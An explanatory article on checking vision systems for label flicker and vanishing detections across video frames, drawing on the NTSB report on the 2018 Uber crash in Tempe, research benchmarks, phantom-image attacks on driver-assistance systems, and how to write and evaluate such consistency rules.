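# Temporal consistency checks for machine perception

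## What a temporal consistency check is and what an alarm proves

A temporal consistency check tests the output of a system that names objects in video. It compares the system's answers for successive images and raises an alarm when those answers could not plausibly all be right. Self-driving cars, drones, robots and traffic cameras depend on such systems, and nobody supplies the correct answers while they operate. The check can work without them because a car remains a car from one instant to the next and does not cease to exist for a thirtieth of a second.

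### From frame to track

A video camera records still images, called frames, at a fixed rate. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, records sweeps, and each sweep also counts as a frame. If a camera above a road records 30 frames a second, successive frames are 33 milliseconds apart, and a car that stays in view for ten frames is visible for about 0.3 seconds. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car moves a little under half a metre between frames and roughly its own length over all ten.

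A neural network called the detector processes each frame and outputs a list of detections, one for every object it finds. Each detection has a bounding box (a rectangle around the object), a label such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. The system discards detections that score below a set threshold. For the first frame of the example, the detector might output a box 120 pixels wide and 80 high, the label "car" and a score of 0.8.

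A second program, the tracker, has to link ten such detections into a track of one car. *Tracking-by-detection in Multi-object Tracking* (Yang, Shim and colleagues, 2026) describes the dominant method as a loop. For each object it already follows, the tracker predicts a box in the new frame, usually by assuming constant velocity. It then measures how much each predicted box overlaps each new detection, chooses the pairing with the best overall match, and adds each paired detection to the object's track. An unmatched detection starts a provisional track, which the tracker confirms once it has lasted a minimum number of frames. The tracker carries an unmatched track forward for a limited time in case the object reappears.

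The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union, the area that two boxes A and B share divided by the area they cover together:

IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If the car's box moves 6 pixels to the right between two frames, the old and new boxes share 114 × 80 = 9,120 pixels and together cover 10,080, a ratio of 0.90. Boxes that do not overlap score 0.

The tracking error that matters most here is the identity switch. Adžemović (2025), in *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking*, describes it as two or more tracks with mixed-up detections, as when a track that began on the car continues on the van beside it. *Calibrating Track-Query Updates at Test Time for Multi-Object Tracking* (2026) defines it as a case where the tracker gives one real target a new track number. The mixed track is the danger for a consistency check because it records two real objects as one.

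### The argument from persistence

Suppose the ten detections on the track are labeled "car" in frames 1 to 5, "bicycle" in frame 6, and "car" in frames 7 to 10. If they all belong to one object, the same label is correct for all of them, since nothing on a road turns into a different kind of object in a third of a second. Because the labels differ, at least one is wrong or the track has joined two objects. We can conclude this without knowing what the object was or watching the video.

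In *Rethinking Temporal Object Detection from Robotic Perspectives*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019) assume that objects move smoothly, without rapid jitter in position and without suddenly appearing or disappearing. They use this premise to score detectors without human labels, which are unavailable in most places where robots work. *Temporal Coherence for Active Learning in Videos* (2019) likewise estimates a detector's errors by linking its detections in nearby frames.

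It is easy to forget that the track may be at fault. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) measured this on a small scale in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*. They ran two rules about objects that appear and disappear too quickly on video of a street, then inspected 50 randomly chosen alarms for each rule by hand. Every alarm marked a real error, either by the detector or in linking its detections. The detector was at fault in 96% of the alarms under one rule and 88% under the other, so the remaining two and six alarms came from the linking. These are small samples from one scene, but they fit the argument.

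The argument also requires frames that are close together in time. Kang and colleagues left the flicker rule out of their test on nuScenes, a driving dataset, because its two frames a second were too sparse. The labels must also be mutually exclusive. *Monitoring Object Detection Abnormalities via Data-Label and Post-Algorithm Abstractions* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) mentions that buses and trucks share a class in KITTI, another driving dataset, so a system that alternated between "bus" and "truck" would not contradict itself under KITTI's scheme.

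Confidence scores can miss a detector's errors for two reasons, according to *TRIM* (2026), a paper on monitoring lidar detectors. Detectors produce wrong answers with high confidence, and an object that the detector misses may leave no candidate detection, so there is no score to inspect. The rules that Kang and colleagues wrote for street video caught errors that ranked as high as the 94th percentile of all boxes by confidence. For a missing box, they used the average score of its neighbours in time. Accuracy on single images can also hide inconsistency over time. *Understanding Image2Video Domain Shift in Food Segmentation* (2026), which followed apples through video clips, found that models with similar accuracy per frame could differ significantly in how often they switched identities or broke a track into pieces.

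### Three kinds of inconsistency

The bicycle in frame 6 is an example of flicker, in which a label changes and changes back, or an object disappears and returns, faster than the real object could. Label flicker is common in some current systems. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (Jamwal, 2026) studied drone video using a model that labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes. Across five scenes, an average of 26% of the points compared changed label from one sampled frame to the next, even after correction for camera movement.

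Whether a check can detect a changed label depends on the tracker. Standard trackers pair only detections with the same label, as Chen and colleagues explain in their 2021 paper. If a car's label changes to "van", such a tracker records one object disappearing and another appearing, so no track contains conflicting labels. Their monitor instead links the boxes by position, without using the labels, and then compares the labels within each track. When they tested it on KITTI data with 180 altered labels, it flagged all 180 and raised two false alarms, which they attribute to objects standing close together.

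An object can also vanish from the detections and return. The detector finds a car in frame 5, misses it in frame 6 and finds it again in frame 7, although the car was in plain view throughout. *Albireo* (2026), a paper on detection with small on-board computers, lists causes that include partial occlusion, motion blur and changes of light or scale. *COVTrack++* (2026) shows that objects can flicker in and out even when successive frames look almost identical, because the confidence score drifts across the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.52, 0.49 and 0.53 would make the object disappear for one frame. Some disappearances are correct, as when a car drives out of view, so Kang and colleagues allow one transition within a set time. They accept a single appearance, but not an appearance followed by a disappearance and a second appearance.

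In the remaining kind, the label stays the same and the box is present in every frame, but its motion or size does not fit the surrounding frames. For example, the car's box has been moving 6 pixels a frame, jumps 80 pixels to one side in frame 6, and returns to its path in frame 7. Or its height doubles for a single frame. In the 2019 paper, Chen and colleagues treat the centre, width and height of the box as signals over time. They use a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into slow and fast components, to measure how much of the movement is rapid jitter. The argument from persistence is somewhat less clear-cut here than for labels, which either agree or don't. Every detector's boxes shift by a few pixels, so someone has to decide how large a jump is too large.

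### What an alarm leaves unknown

Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, distinguish fault detection, which establishes that something has failed, from fault identification, which establishes what failed. A single comparison can detect a fault but not identify it. They write that a disagreement between two outputs shows only that one of them failed or that the test gave a false alarm.

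Comparing labels across more frames can establish a minimum number of errors. Suppose the tracker has correctly followed one object, so that one label is correct for all n frames, and let m be the number of times the most frequent label occurs. At most m labels can be right, so at least n − m are wrong. Nine "car" labels and one "bicycle" mean at least one error, while six "car" and four "van" mean at least four. In both cases all ten labels may be wrong, because the correct label may not appear at all.

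An alarm does not prove that the label that differs from the rest is the wrong one. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) gives conditions for identifying faulty units, using a theory that engineers first developed for computer processors that test one another. Identifying up to t faulty units among n with certainty requires, among other conditions, that n ≥ 2t + 1, so the sound units must form a majority. Ten units therefore allow at most four faults. The theory assumes that the number of faults stays within this limit, but nothing guarantees that it will in ten frames of video. Suppose the detector misreads a truck as a car in nine frames and labels it correctly in one. The alarm is justified, but a majority vote would discard the only correct label. This can easily happen because successive frames look nearly alike and pass through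 the same network, so whatever misleads the detector in one frame is likely to mislead it in the next.

The alarm does not show the cause either, because motion blur, a score close to the threshold and an identity switch can all produce the same break in a track.

### Consistency does not show correctness

The table uses the earlier example of the car, which is actually present in all ten frames, and shows the number of wrong frames alongside the result of a check.

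| Output over ten frames | Frames in error | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| "car" throughout | 0 | no |
| "car", but "bicycle" in frame 6 | 1 | yes |
| "car", but no detection in frame 6 | 1 | yes |
| "car" throughout, but the box jumps aside in frame 6 | 1 | yes |
| "bicycle" throughout | 10 | no |
| no detection in any frame | 10 | no |

When a track correctly follows one object, disagreement among its labels proves that at least one label is wrong, but agreement shows only that the labels are all right or all wrong in the same way. A check on consistency alone therefore cannot find a steady error, which is a wrong output that stays the same from frame to frame, no matter how well an engineer tunes the check.

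Jamwal warns that his stability measures do not measure correctness, because repeated observations can consistently support the wrong class. Similarly, Antonante and colleagues note that if two object classifiers trained on similar data report the same incorrect label, comparing them cannot detect the failure. The extreme case is an object that the detector never finds. Adžemović distinguishes an object missed at one moment from an object missed for the entire video, and only the first kind of miss can interrupt a track. In the 2019 scoring scheme of Chen and colleagues, a wholly missed object does not affect the measured continuity or stability.

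A lack of alarms can also mean that there was nothing to compare. Jamwal divided the scenes below his drone into 20-centimetre cubes and computed, for each cube, the share of the evidence that favoured its leading label. The average was 0.957, but this is weak evidence of stability, because a cube appeared in only 1.51 frames on average and a cube that appears once always scores 1. Similarly, a detection that lasts one frame has no neighbouring detections that could conflict with it.

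### Smoothing, accidents and attacks

Many systems already reduce flicker by smoothing, which changes a frame's output to agree with its neighbours. A check reports the disagreement without changing the output. Stanford DAWN's *Model Assertions as a Tool for Quality Assurance and Improving ML Models* shows both on security-camera footage in which the box around a car blinks on and off. The assertion reports the gap, and a separate corrective rule fills in the missing box from the frames before and after it.

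Smoothing can improve the output, but it has drawbacks. *Albireo* keeps a confirmed object through at most two consecutive missed frames by default, so that the system does not go on reporting a box without support from the detector. The 2019 method of Chen and colleagues suppresses any track until it has lasted more than ten frames. This removes many false detections, but it would also remove the car in the example, which is in view for exactly ten. Smoothing also assumes which frame is wrong, which an alarm does not establish. Once a program has filled the gap in frame 6, a later check cannot detect it, so the check needs the detector's raw output.

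The errors so far have been accidental, like those that Kang and colleagues connect with a fatal self-driving crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. People can also cause the same symptoms on purpose. An adversarial patch, a pattern designed to make a model misread a scene, may change a label for a few frames, and *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (2025) deals with identity errors that an attacker deliberately provokes. The argument from persistence still applies because it doesn't depend on what caused the error. The asymmetry also applies, and it matters more here because an attacker who knows about the check has a strong reason to keep the false output steady.

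## Errors that show as flicker: the Tempe crash, ordinary video and brief projections

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was testing as a self-driving car struck and killed a woman walking a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car's automated system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash. It then repeatedly changed its label for her, and after each change it ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path.

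### The last six seconds in Tempe

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States. Its *Vehicle Automation Report* reconstructs the crash sequence from data that Uber supplied. The SUV carried a lidar on its roof, eight radars and ten cameras. The system combined their data to label each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", which meant unknown.

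The system used the label to predict the object's path. It assigned a goal to most kinds of object. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would probably continue along that lane. It combined the goal with the object's previous positions, called the tracking history. An object labeled "other" had no goal, so the system treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the SUV's way.

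| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (from radar) | none |
| 5.2 | other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | static |
| 4.2 | vehicle | static |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the left of the SUV |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and other, alternating several times | static at each change, along the left lane when the label held |
| 2.6 | bicycle | static |
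| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | unknown | static, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the SUV's lane, fully on its path |

The word "static" recurs because the software stopped using an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed. A single position does not show which way an object is moving, so after each change the system predicted that the woman would stay where she was, although she was still crossing the road toward the SUV's lane. If the label then held for a few tenths of a second, the system had enough new positions to predict movement, until the label changed again.

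At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer right, around an object it classified as stationary. At 1.2 seconds, it placed the pedestrian fully in the SUV's path. It registered an emergency only then, when it could no longer steer around her.

Uber had defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the braking force faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the system held back its planned braking for one second, a delay Uber called action suppression. During that second, the system was to verify the hazard and look for another path, or the human operator was to take over. Uber had added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake violently.

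The second ended 0.2 seconds before impact. The system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, and the operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, at 39 miles an hour. The Volvo's own emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize one of two conflicting commands.

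The suppression had a limited effect on the braking. Based on the recorded speeds, the SUV was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the emergency began. By rough arithmetic, it needed nearly 40 metres to stop within Uber's braking limits. The system was designed not to brake hard just to reduce the severity of a collision that the permitted braking could not prevent. Without the suppression, the system would mainly have alerted the operator one second earlier, which might still have mattered.

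A correct prediction earlier, 2.6 seconds before impact, would have left room to stop. The SUV was then about 50 metres away, and the same arithmetic gives a stopping distance of a little over 40 metres.

### What the changing labels explain

A steady label might not have prevented the crash. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the label had held long enough for the system to predict movement, but it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would travel along the left lane, in the direction of traffic, when she was walking across it. The error came from the goal attached to the labels "vehicle" and "bicycle", and the system would have attached the same goal if it had labelled her a vehicle throughout.

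Smoothing would not have corrected the labels either. The system never labeled her a pedestrian, so a majority vote could only have chosen among "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". The NTSB attributes this to the system's design, which did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Even with the correct label, the system would not have assigned her a goal at that spot, but it could have predicted a path from her observed speed if it had kept detecting her as a pedestrian.

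The flicker was nevertheless good evidence that the labels were unreliable. "Other" only means that the system has not identified the object, so alternating between "vehicle" and "other" is not a strict contradiction. A single change from "other" to "vehicle" may reflect a better view as the car gets closer. Several reversals in 1.1 seconds are harder to explain this way, and the change from "vehicle" to "bicycle" 2.6 seconds before impact is a contradiction. A check could have raised an alarm by then, and perhaps a second earlier. Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

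An alarm would not have identified the object in the road as a pedestrian, but the car did not need that information to slow down for it.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's previous locations when its label changes. It also removed the action suppression and raised the limit on how quickly braking could build up, from 5 to 20 m/s³. It let the car brake hard to soften an unavoidable collision, and left the Volvo's emergency braking switched on. Uber told the investigators that removing the suppression had not increased false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 miles an hour.

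Uber also ran its own simulation, replaying the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. It reported that the new version correctly labeled the woman as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, and would have begun to brake more than 4 seconds before it. The new version also included other changes. Because it labeled her correctly, the replay cannot show what would have happened if the system had kept her previous positions but continued to change her label.

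### Near-identical frames, different answers

Flicker also occurs in easy cases, not only in hard ones like a pedestrian with a bicycle on a dark road. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) measured how often a model gives a wrong answer on a video frame that looks almost the same as its neighbours. They mainly tested classifiers, which label a whole image without drawing boxes.

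They chose one frame at random from each video, called the anchor, and took up to ten frames on either side of it, about 0.3 seconds each way. Neighbouring frames can differ a good deal when the camera or the object moves fast, so four trained reviewers compared each neighbour with its anchor. They rejected pairs with significant motion or a change in background or blur, and pairs in which a distinctive feature, such as a dog's face, was visible in only one frame. They reviewed 71,660 pairs and kept about 81%. This left 3,139 sets of similar frames, 57,897 images in all, in two collections named ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust.

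Each model received two scores. The first was its ordinary accuracy on the anchors. For the second, a set counted as correct only if the model was right on every frame in it:

acc_worst = 1 − (1/N) Σᵢ max_b L(f(b), yᵢ)

N is the number of sets, b runs over the frames in set i, f(b) is the model's label for frame b, and yᵢ is the correct label. L is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so its maximum over a set is 1 if the model mislabels any frame.

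All 45 classifiers did worse on this score, by roughly 12 to 20 percentage points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 8 to 19 on YTBB-Robust. The best model, a ResNet-152 network with extra training on video frames, fell from 84.8% to 70.2% on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and from 92.9% to 84.7% on YTBB-Robust. In at least 14.6% of the ImageNet-Vid-Robust sets, then, this model was right on the anchor and wrong on a frame that people judged to be similar. Comparing frames could expose those errors. It might not expose the errors on the 15.2% of anchors that the model got wrong, since the model may have given the same wrong label to every frame in the set.

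The positions of the boxes were unstable too. Shankar and colleagues tested three detectors using mean average precision, a standard 0-to-100 measure of detection accuracy. One, a version of Faster R-CNN, dropped from 62.8 to 48.8 on the worst frames. When they ignored the labels and scored only the position of the boxes, its score still dropped from 76.6 to 64.2.

Scoring a classifier on its worst frame of about twenty is a severe test, and a viewer watching the video would see the correct label most of the time. Shankar and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier study by Gu and colleagues, which used a less strict score and found that the best classifiers lost only about 3% on frames up to 0.3 seconds away. Still, the worst frame is a reasonable concern for a car that acts on every frame. Training on images with added noise, blur or compression artefacts did not substantially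 reduce the drop in accuracy, which suggests that damage from video compression was not the main cause.

### Flicker in systems of 2025 and 2026

The models in that study are now several generations old. Researchers have since measured stability in several ways, and their figures range from well under 1% to more than half, depending on what they count.

The simplest measure is the flip rate, which *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) uses for a system that reads traffic signs from a moving vehicle. It is the share of successive frame pairs on a track in which the label changes. For a track with labels y₁ to y_L:

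flip rate = (number of t with yₜ ≠ yₜ₊₁) / (L − 1)

In the earlier example, a car is labeled a bicycle only in frame 6 of ten. The label changes twice across nine pairs of consecutive frames, so the flip rate is 2/9, or 0.22. An error that stays the same in every frame has a flip rate of 0.

*WASABI* (2026), a paper on mapping road lanes, suggests that this blind spot probably matters in practice. Over 16 driving sequences, the labels for lane boundaries flickered at a rate of 0.0389 in the original perception model and 0.0271 after correction. The accuracy of the corrected labels was only between 0.74 and 0.83, depending on the category. If around a fifth of the labels are wrong but fewer than 3% change from one frame to the next, most of the wrong ones must persist for many frames. This comparison is approximate, because the two figures may not count the same boundaries. Tracking boundaries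 across frames contributed little to the improvement in stability, since the flicker rate was 0.0278 without it.

Under favourable conditions, labels can be very steady. *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025) describes a fixed lidar beside a road. A reference car drove past it 19 times, and the system labelled it "car" in 99.6% of frames. The exceptions came as the car entered the field of view, before the system's estimate of the car's dimensions had settled. Of 48 real objects, 47 had the right label for most of their track. The other was a cyclist who rode straight toward the lidar and so looked as narrow as a pedestrian, and a majority vote would have kept that error, as it would have in Tempe.

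*Multi-Object Tracking Consistently Improves Wildlife Inference* (2026) gives examples in which a classifier at first labels a rabbit as a swan and a cat, and a deer's label moves among horse, roe deer, fallow deer and red deer. The researchers chose these clips to illustrate the problem, so the clips don't show how common it is. Labeling a rabbit as a swan is an absurd mistake, whereas the deer's label moves partly among species that look alike.

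Drone video had the highest rate of label changes. Jamwal compared the labels at the same pixel in successive sampled frames, and they changed at 15.7% to 29.5% of pixels, depending on the model. Camera movement accounts for some of this, because the same pixel may show different ground in the next frame. Correcting for that movement lowered one model's average by only about four points, from 30.3% to the 26% given earlier.

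*Albireo* provides the most useful recent figures on vanishing objects. It tested three current detectors on about 40,000 frames of dashcam video. In 61% of frames, YOLO26x failed to match at least one object that the system had already confirmed, and YOLO11x and RF-DETR each did so in 56%. These percentages count whole frames, and each frame of a busy street contains many objects that could go missing. They also combine detector mistakes with real occlusions, such as a car passing behind a truck. The video ran at only five frames a second, so objects had 200 milliseconds to move or disappear between frames.

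Still, many of the missing objects were really there. When *Albireo* filled gaps of up to two frames with predicted boxes, average precision for YOLO26x was 0.617, compared with 0.577 for a version that dropped an object as soon as the detector missed it. The predicted boxes could raise the score only if many of them fell on real objects. Filling gaps of five or eight frames lowered accuracy, because boxes stayed on the screen after their objects had gone.

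### Flashing lights and half-second phantoms

An external light source can also cause flicker. For *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) used the front camera of a Tesla Model 3 to film a parked car with emergency lights on its roof, then ran detectors on the recording. With the lights off, the detectors' confidence in the car detection stayed above 0.9. With the lights flashing, it fluctuated and at times fell below 0.4. One detector scored the car 0.98 in a frame with the lights off and 0.03 in a frame with them on.

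In footage from another camera, the confidence scores rose and fell about 1.3 times a second. A light sensor aimed at the lamp recorded the same frequency, which suggests that the lamp caused the changes. The effect was strongest in the dark. Feldman and colleagues tried three trackers, and none helped. They began the work because of 16 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit parked emergency vehicles. However, they had no access to Tesla's detector, so their results may not explain those crashes. They also point out that someone could set up such lights on purpose.

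A deliberate attack can do the reverse and make an object appear where there is none. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) showed images of objects for a fraction of a second to the driver-assistance systems in a Tesla Model X and a Mobileye 630, a camera unit that warns the driver. They call these images phantoms because the images have no depth. The Tesla braked when they projected a pedestrian onto the road, and the Mobileye gave a false notification when they projected a road sign.

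In a later experiment, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021), in *Demo*, inserted a phantom stop sign into nine consecutive frames of a McDonald's commercial, so that it appeared for 500 milliseconds. They played the commercial on a 42-inch television in the middle of a campus road and drove a Tesla toward it with Autopilot engaged. The car detected the sign and stopped in the road.

Accounts differ on how short a phantom can be and still fool a driver-assistance system. Ben-Gurion University's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, a republished *Wired* article, gives 0.42 seconds as enough to fool the Tesla reliably and an eighth of a second for the Mobileye. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, on the project page for *Phantom of the ADAS*, give 125 milliseconds (an eighth of a second) for the Tesla. The longer figure is safer to use for the Tesla.

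A real stop sign does not disappear after half a second, so the phantom violates persistence as clearly as any flicker does. But at 30 frames a second, half a second is 15 frames, and a check that looks only for objects that come and go within two or three frames would miss it. The system also detects the sign consistently while it is on the screen, so the contradiction arises only when the sign disappears, and by then the car may already be braking.

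To prevent the reaction, the system would have to wait to act on an object until it had lasted longer than the phantom. Waiting more than half a second would have kept the system from reacting to the stop sign in the commercial, but it would also have delayed its response to real signs and pedestrians by the same amount. An attacker could still get around the delay by leaving the sign up for longer, although drivers would then be more likely to notice it. Nassi and colleagues propose using four neural networks to judge whether an object is real from its light, surface, context and depth rather than its duration.

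Charlie Miller, who led vehicle security at the self-driving company Cruise, told *Wired* that a picture on a billboard would not have fooled lidar, because lidar measures distance. Nassi answered that a car that ignores anything its other sensors don't confirm will probably have some accidents. The same objection applies to a car that waits before reacting. Uber's action suppression was in effect a persistence requirement, because it delayed braking for one second while the system verified the hazard. One second is longer than any of these phantoms lasted. In Tempe the hazard was real, and by the end of that second the SUV was three to four metres from the point of impact.

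## Writing the rule for labels that change and objects that vanish

A check for flicker can be a short program. Kang and colleagues wrote one rule for objects that vanish and return and another for objects that appear too briefly. Each rule is 18 lines of Python, excluding helper functions such as the one that measures overlap. The program has to link detections into tracks and count how often the object appears or disappears within a window of T seconds. It also has to be given the attributes of a track that must stay constant.

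### Linking the detections

The car in the earlier examples had a box 120 pixels wide that moved 6 pixels a frame at 30 frames a second. At 10 frames a second it moves 18 pixels a frame, and its old and new boxes have an intersection over union of 102/138, or 0.74. If the detector misses the car for one frame, the boxes on either side of the gap are 36 pixels apart and the ratio drops to 84/156, or 0.54. A program that compares those two boxes and requires a ratio of 0.6 would treat them as two different cars, so it would lose the track and miss the gap it was supposed to report.

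If the program predicts the next box by assuming constant velocity, the predicted box moves with the car during the gap and overlaps the returning detection almost completely. The program also has to keep an unmatched track for as long as the longest gap it is meant to catch. If it drops the track sooner, the returning car gets a new identifier and the record no longer contains a gap. The program has to match boxes by position, not label, or no track will contain two different labels.

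The cars in the street video had no unique identifier such as a license plate number, so Kang and colleagues gave each new box an identifier and kept it for as long as the box persisted. An earlier version of the flicker rule, which Stanford DAWN published as a Python sketch, does not use tracks. For each car box in the current frame, it looks for similar boxes in the previous ten or so frames. If one of those frames has no similar box but an even earlier frame does, the car has flickered.

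The loops in that sketch run from a higher frame number to a lower one. Python's range function counts upward unless given a negative step, so if the code is copied as printed, the loops would never execute and the check would never raise an alarm. The result would look the same as that of a detector that never flickers, so it helps to test any new rule first on a sequence with a known gap.

### What must match, and for how long

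In the interface that Kang and colleagues designed, the developer provides two functions and a number. Here y is a single output of the model, such as one box in one frame.

- Id(y) returns an identifier, which shows which outputs belong to the same thing.
- Attrs(y) returns the attributes that must be the same wherever that identifier occurs.
- T is the shortest time, in seconds, for which an identifier may plausibly be present or absent.

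For street video, Id returns the track number and Attrs returns the label. For television news, where the models recognize faces, Id can return the person's name and Attrs the gender and hair colour. OMG, a software library, generates yes-or-no rules from these inputs.

Any two outputs with the same identifier must have the same attributes. This rule doesn't use T, so one "truck" label among a thousand "car" labels on a track raises an alarm, however far apart the frames are.

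The rule for presence counts transitions. Let p_k be 1 if the identifier has a detection in frame k and 0 if it does not. A transition occurs at frame k when

p_k ≠ p_(k−1)

and by default the library allows at most one transition in any window of T seconds. Two transitions closer together than T mean either that the object was briefly absent between two appearances or that it was briefly present between two absences. On the street video, Kang and colleagues ran two such rules, named "flicker" and "appear". They do not define "appear" separately, but the name suggests that it covers the brief presence and "flicker" the brief absence.

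A developer can also apply the transition count to labels, as in the heart-monitoring example. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm, and medical guidelines require at least 30 seconds of signal to diagnose it. The rule uses the predicted rhythm as the identifier and sets the time window T to 30 seconds. If the prediction changes from normal to fibrillation and back within that time, the rule fires because "fibrillation" has appeared and disappeared too fast. If the prediction changes once and stays changed, the rule counts only one transition and doesn't fire.

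The same method would work for road scenes if each identifier combined a track with its label, such as "track 7 as a truck". The check would then allow a detector to correct itself once as a car comes closer, but still catch a label that changes and changes back. It would miss a single lasting change from "car" to "bicycle", which the stricter attribute rule catches, although at least one of those labels must be wrong. Neither version suits an attribute that can really change, such as the colour of a traffic light.

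### A worked example

Suppose a camera records 10 frames a second, T is 0.5 seconds, and the tracker has correctly linked one car through ten frames. The detector labels it "truck" in frame 3 and misses it in frame 6.

| Frame | Time (s) | Output | Alarm | Proposed correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | car | | |
| 2 | 0.1 | car | | |
| 3 | 0.2 | truck | label rule | change "truck" to "car" |
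| 4 | 0.3 | car | | |
| 5 | 0.4 | car | | |
| 6 | 0.5 | missing | | |
| 7 | 0.6 | car | flicker rule | add a "car" box to frame 6 |
| 8 | 0.7 | car | | |
| 9 | 0.8 | car | | |
| 10 | 0.9 | car | | |

The label rule can fire as soon as frame 3 arrives, because "truck" conflicts with the two labels before it. The library proposes the most common value on the track as the correction. Eight of the nine labels are "car", so it proposes "car" for frame 3, but this is a guess because the majority can be wrong.

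The flicker rule cannot fire in frame 6, because the car's disappearance is only one transition and the car might have driven out of view. The car's return in frame 7 is a second transition, 0.1 seconds after the first, and it makes the record inconsistent. The library can fill the gap only if the developer supplies a function that generates the missing box, for instance by averaging the boxes in frames 5 and 7. If the left edge of the box was at pixel 172 in frame 5 and at 208 in frame 7, the average puts it at 190 in frame 6.

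With these settings, the flicker rule catches gaps of one to four frames. A five-frame gap lasts 0.5 seconds, which is not less than T. A larger T would catch longer gaps, but it would also flag more cars that really went out of sight for a moment. The nuScenes driving data has two frames a second, so even a one-frame gap lasts 0.5 seconds, and the rule with T = 0.5 could never fire.

If the tracker pairs only boxes with equal labels, the car's track in the example has gaps in frames 3 and 6, and a separate truck exists for a single frame. The label rule doesn't fire, but the flicker rule fires on both gaps and the appear rule fires on the truck. Adding two car boxes and removing the truck gives the same corrected sequence as before. This works only because the label changed back. If the detector had kept reporting a truck from frame 3 onward, this tracker would have recorded one car leaving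 and one truck arriving, each with a single transition, and no rule would have fired.

### How often the alarms were right

Kang and colleagues tested their rules on four tasks. For street video, they used SSD, a detector trained on still images. For driving, they used SSD on the camera images in nuScenes and a second detector on the lidar data. For the heart task, they used a neural network that classifies single-lead recordings. For television news, they used 50 hour-long segments in which models and people had already labelled faces, identities and hair colours.

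The table gives each rule's precision, the share of 50 hand-checked alarms that marked a real error.

| Rule | Task | Fires when | Precision, model errors only | Precision, with identifier errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flicker | street video | an object vanishes and soon returns | 96% | 100% |
| appear | street video | an object appears and soon vanishes | 88% | 100% |
| news | television | a face's attributes change within a scene | 100% | 100% |
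| ECG | heart recordings | the rhythm changes and changes back within 30 s | 100% | 100% |
| multibox | street video and driving | three vehicle boxes overlap heavily | 100% | not applicable |
| agree | driving | lidar and camera boxes do not match | 98% | not applicable |

Multibox and agree compare outputs at a single moment, so their results don't measure consistency over time. For flicker and appear, the gap between the two columns is the share of alarms that came from the linking rather than from the detector. This gap matters if an engineer uses the alarms to count the detector's mistakes, because about one in eight alarms from the appear rule would be counted wrongly.

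With samples of 50, the 95% confidence interval for the 88% figure runs from about 76% to 95%, and a rule with 50 correct alarms out of 50 could still have a true precision of 93%. The researchers who supplied the television segments also already knew that those segments were problematic. An alarm is more likely to be right where errors are common, so the 100% may not hold for ordinary footage.

The study did not measure the rules' recall, the share of all errors that set off an alarm. A rule that fires once a day and is always right has a precision of 100%, even if it misses most errors. Measuring recall would require labeling a stretch of video by hand and counting the errors the rules missed, including all those that stay the same from frame to frame.

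The closest thing to a recall figure comes from a side experiment on human labels. Kang and colleagues paid Scale AI, a labeling company, to label 1,000 random frames of the street video. They checked the resulting 469 boxes and found 32 with the wrong label. A rule that tracked objects and compared their labels across frames caught four of the 32, or 12.5%. This probably understates what the rule could do on a detector's continuous output, because few frames picked at random from a long video are close enough together to compare. People also make different mistakes from a detector, and someone who mistakes a van for a truck in one frame may well do so in the next.

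The rules are useful more for the kind of errors they catch than for the number. The street-video rules caught some high-confidence errors that a team reviewing only low-confidence detections would have missed.

### Retraining on the corrections

The proposed corrections can serve as training data. Kang and colleagues took 1,000 additional frames of street video, 750 that had set off the flicker rule and 250 chosen at random, and retrained the detector on automatically corrected labels, with no human labeling. On video from a different day, the detector's mean average precision (mAP) rose from 34.4 to 49.9.

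To compute mAP, an evaluator ranks all detections with a given label by confidence, from highest to lowest. A detection counts as correct if it overlaps a real object of that kind closely enough and no higher-ranked detection has already claimed the object. In its simplest form, the average precision for one label is

AP = (1/G) Σ (correct detections in the top k) / k

where G is the number of real objects and the sum runs over the ranks k at which a correct detection stands. Suppose there are two real cars and the detector reports three, of which the first and third are correct. The precision is 1/1 at the first and 2/3 at the third, so AP is (1 + 0.67)/2, or 0.83. A car that the detector never finds adds nothing to the sum but still counts in G. Averaging AP over all the labels gives mAP, usually on a scale of 0 to 100.

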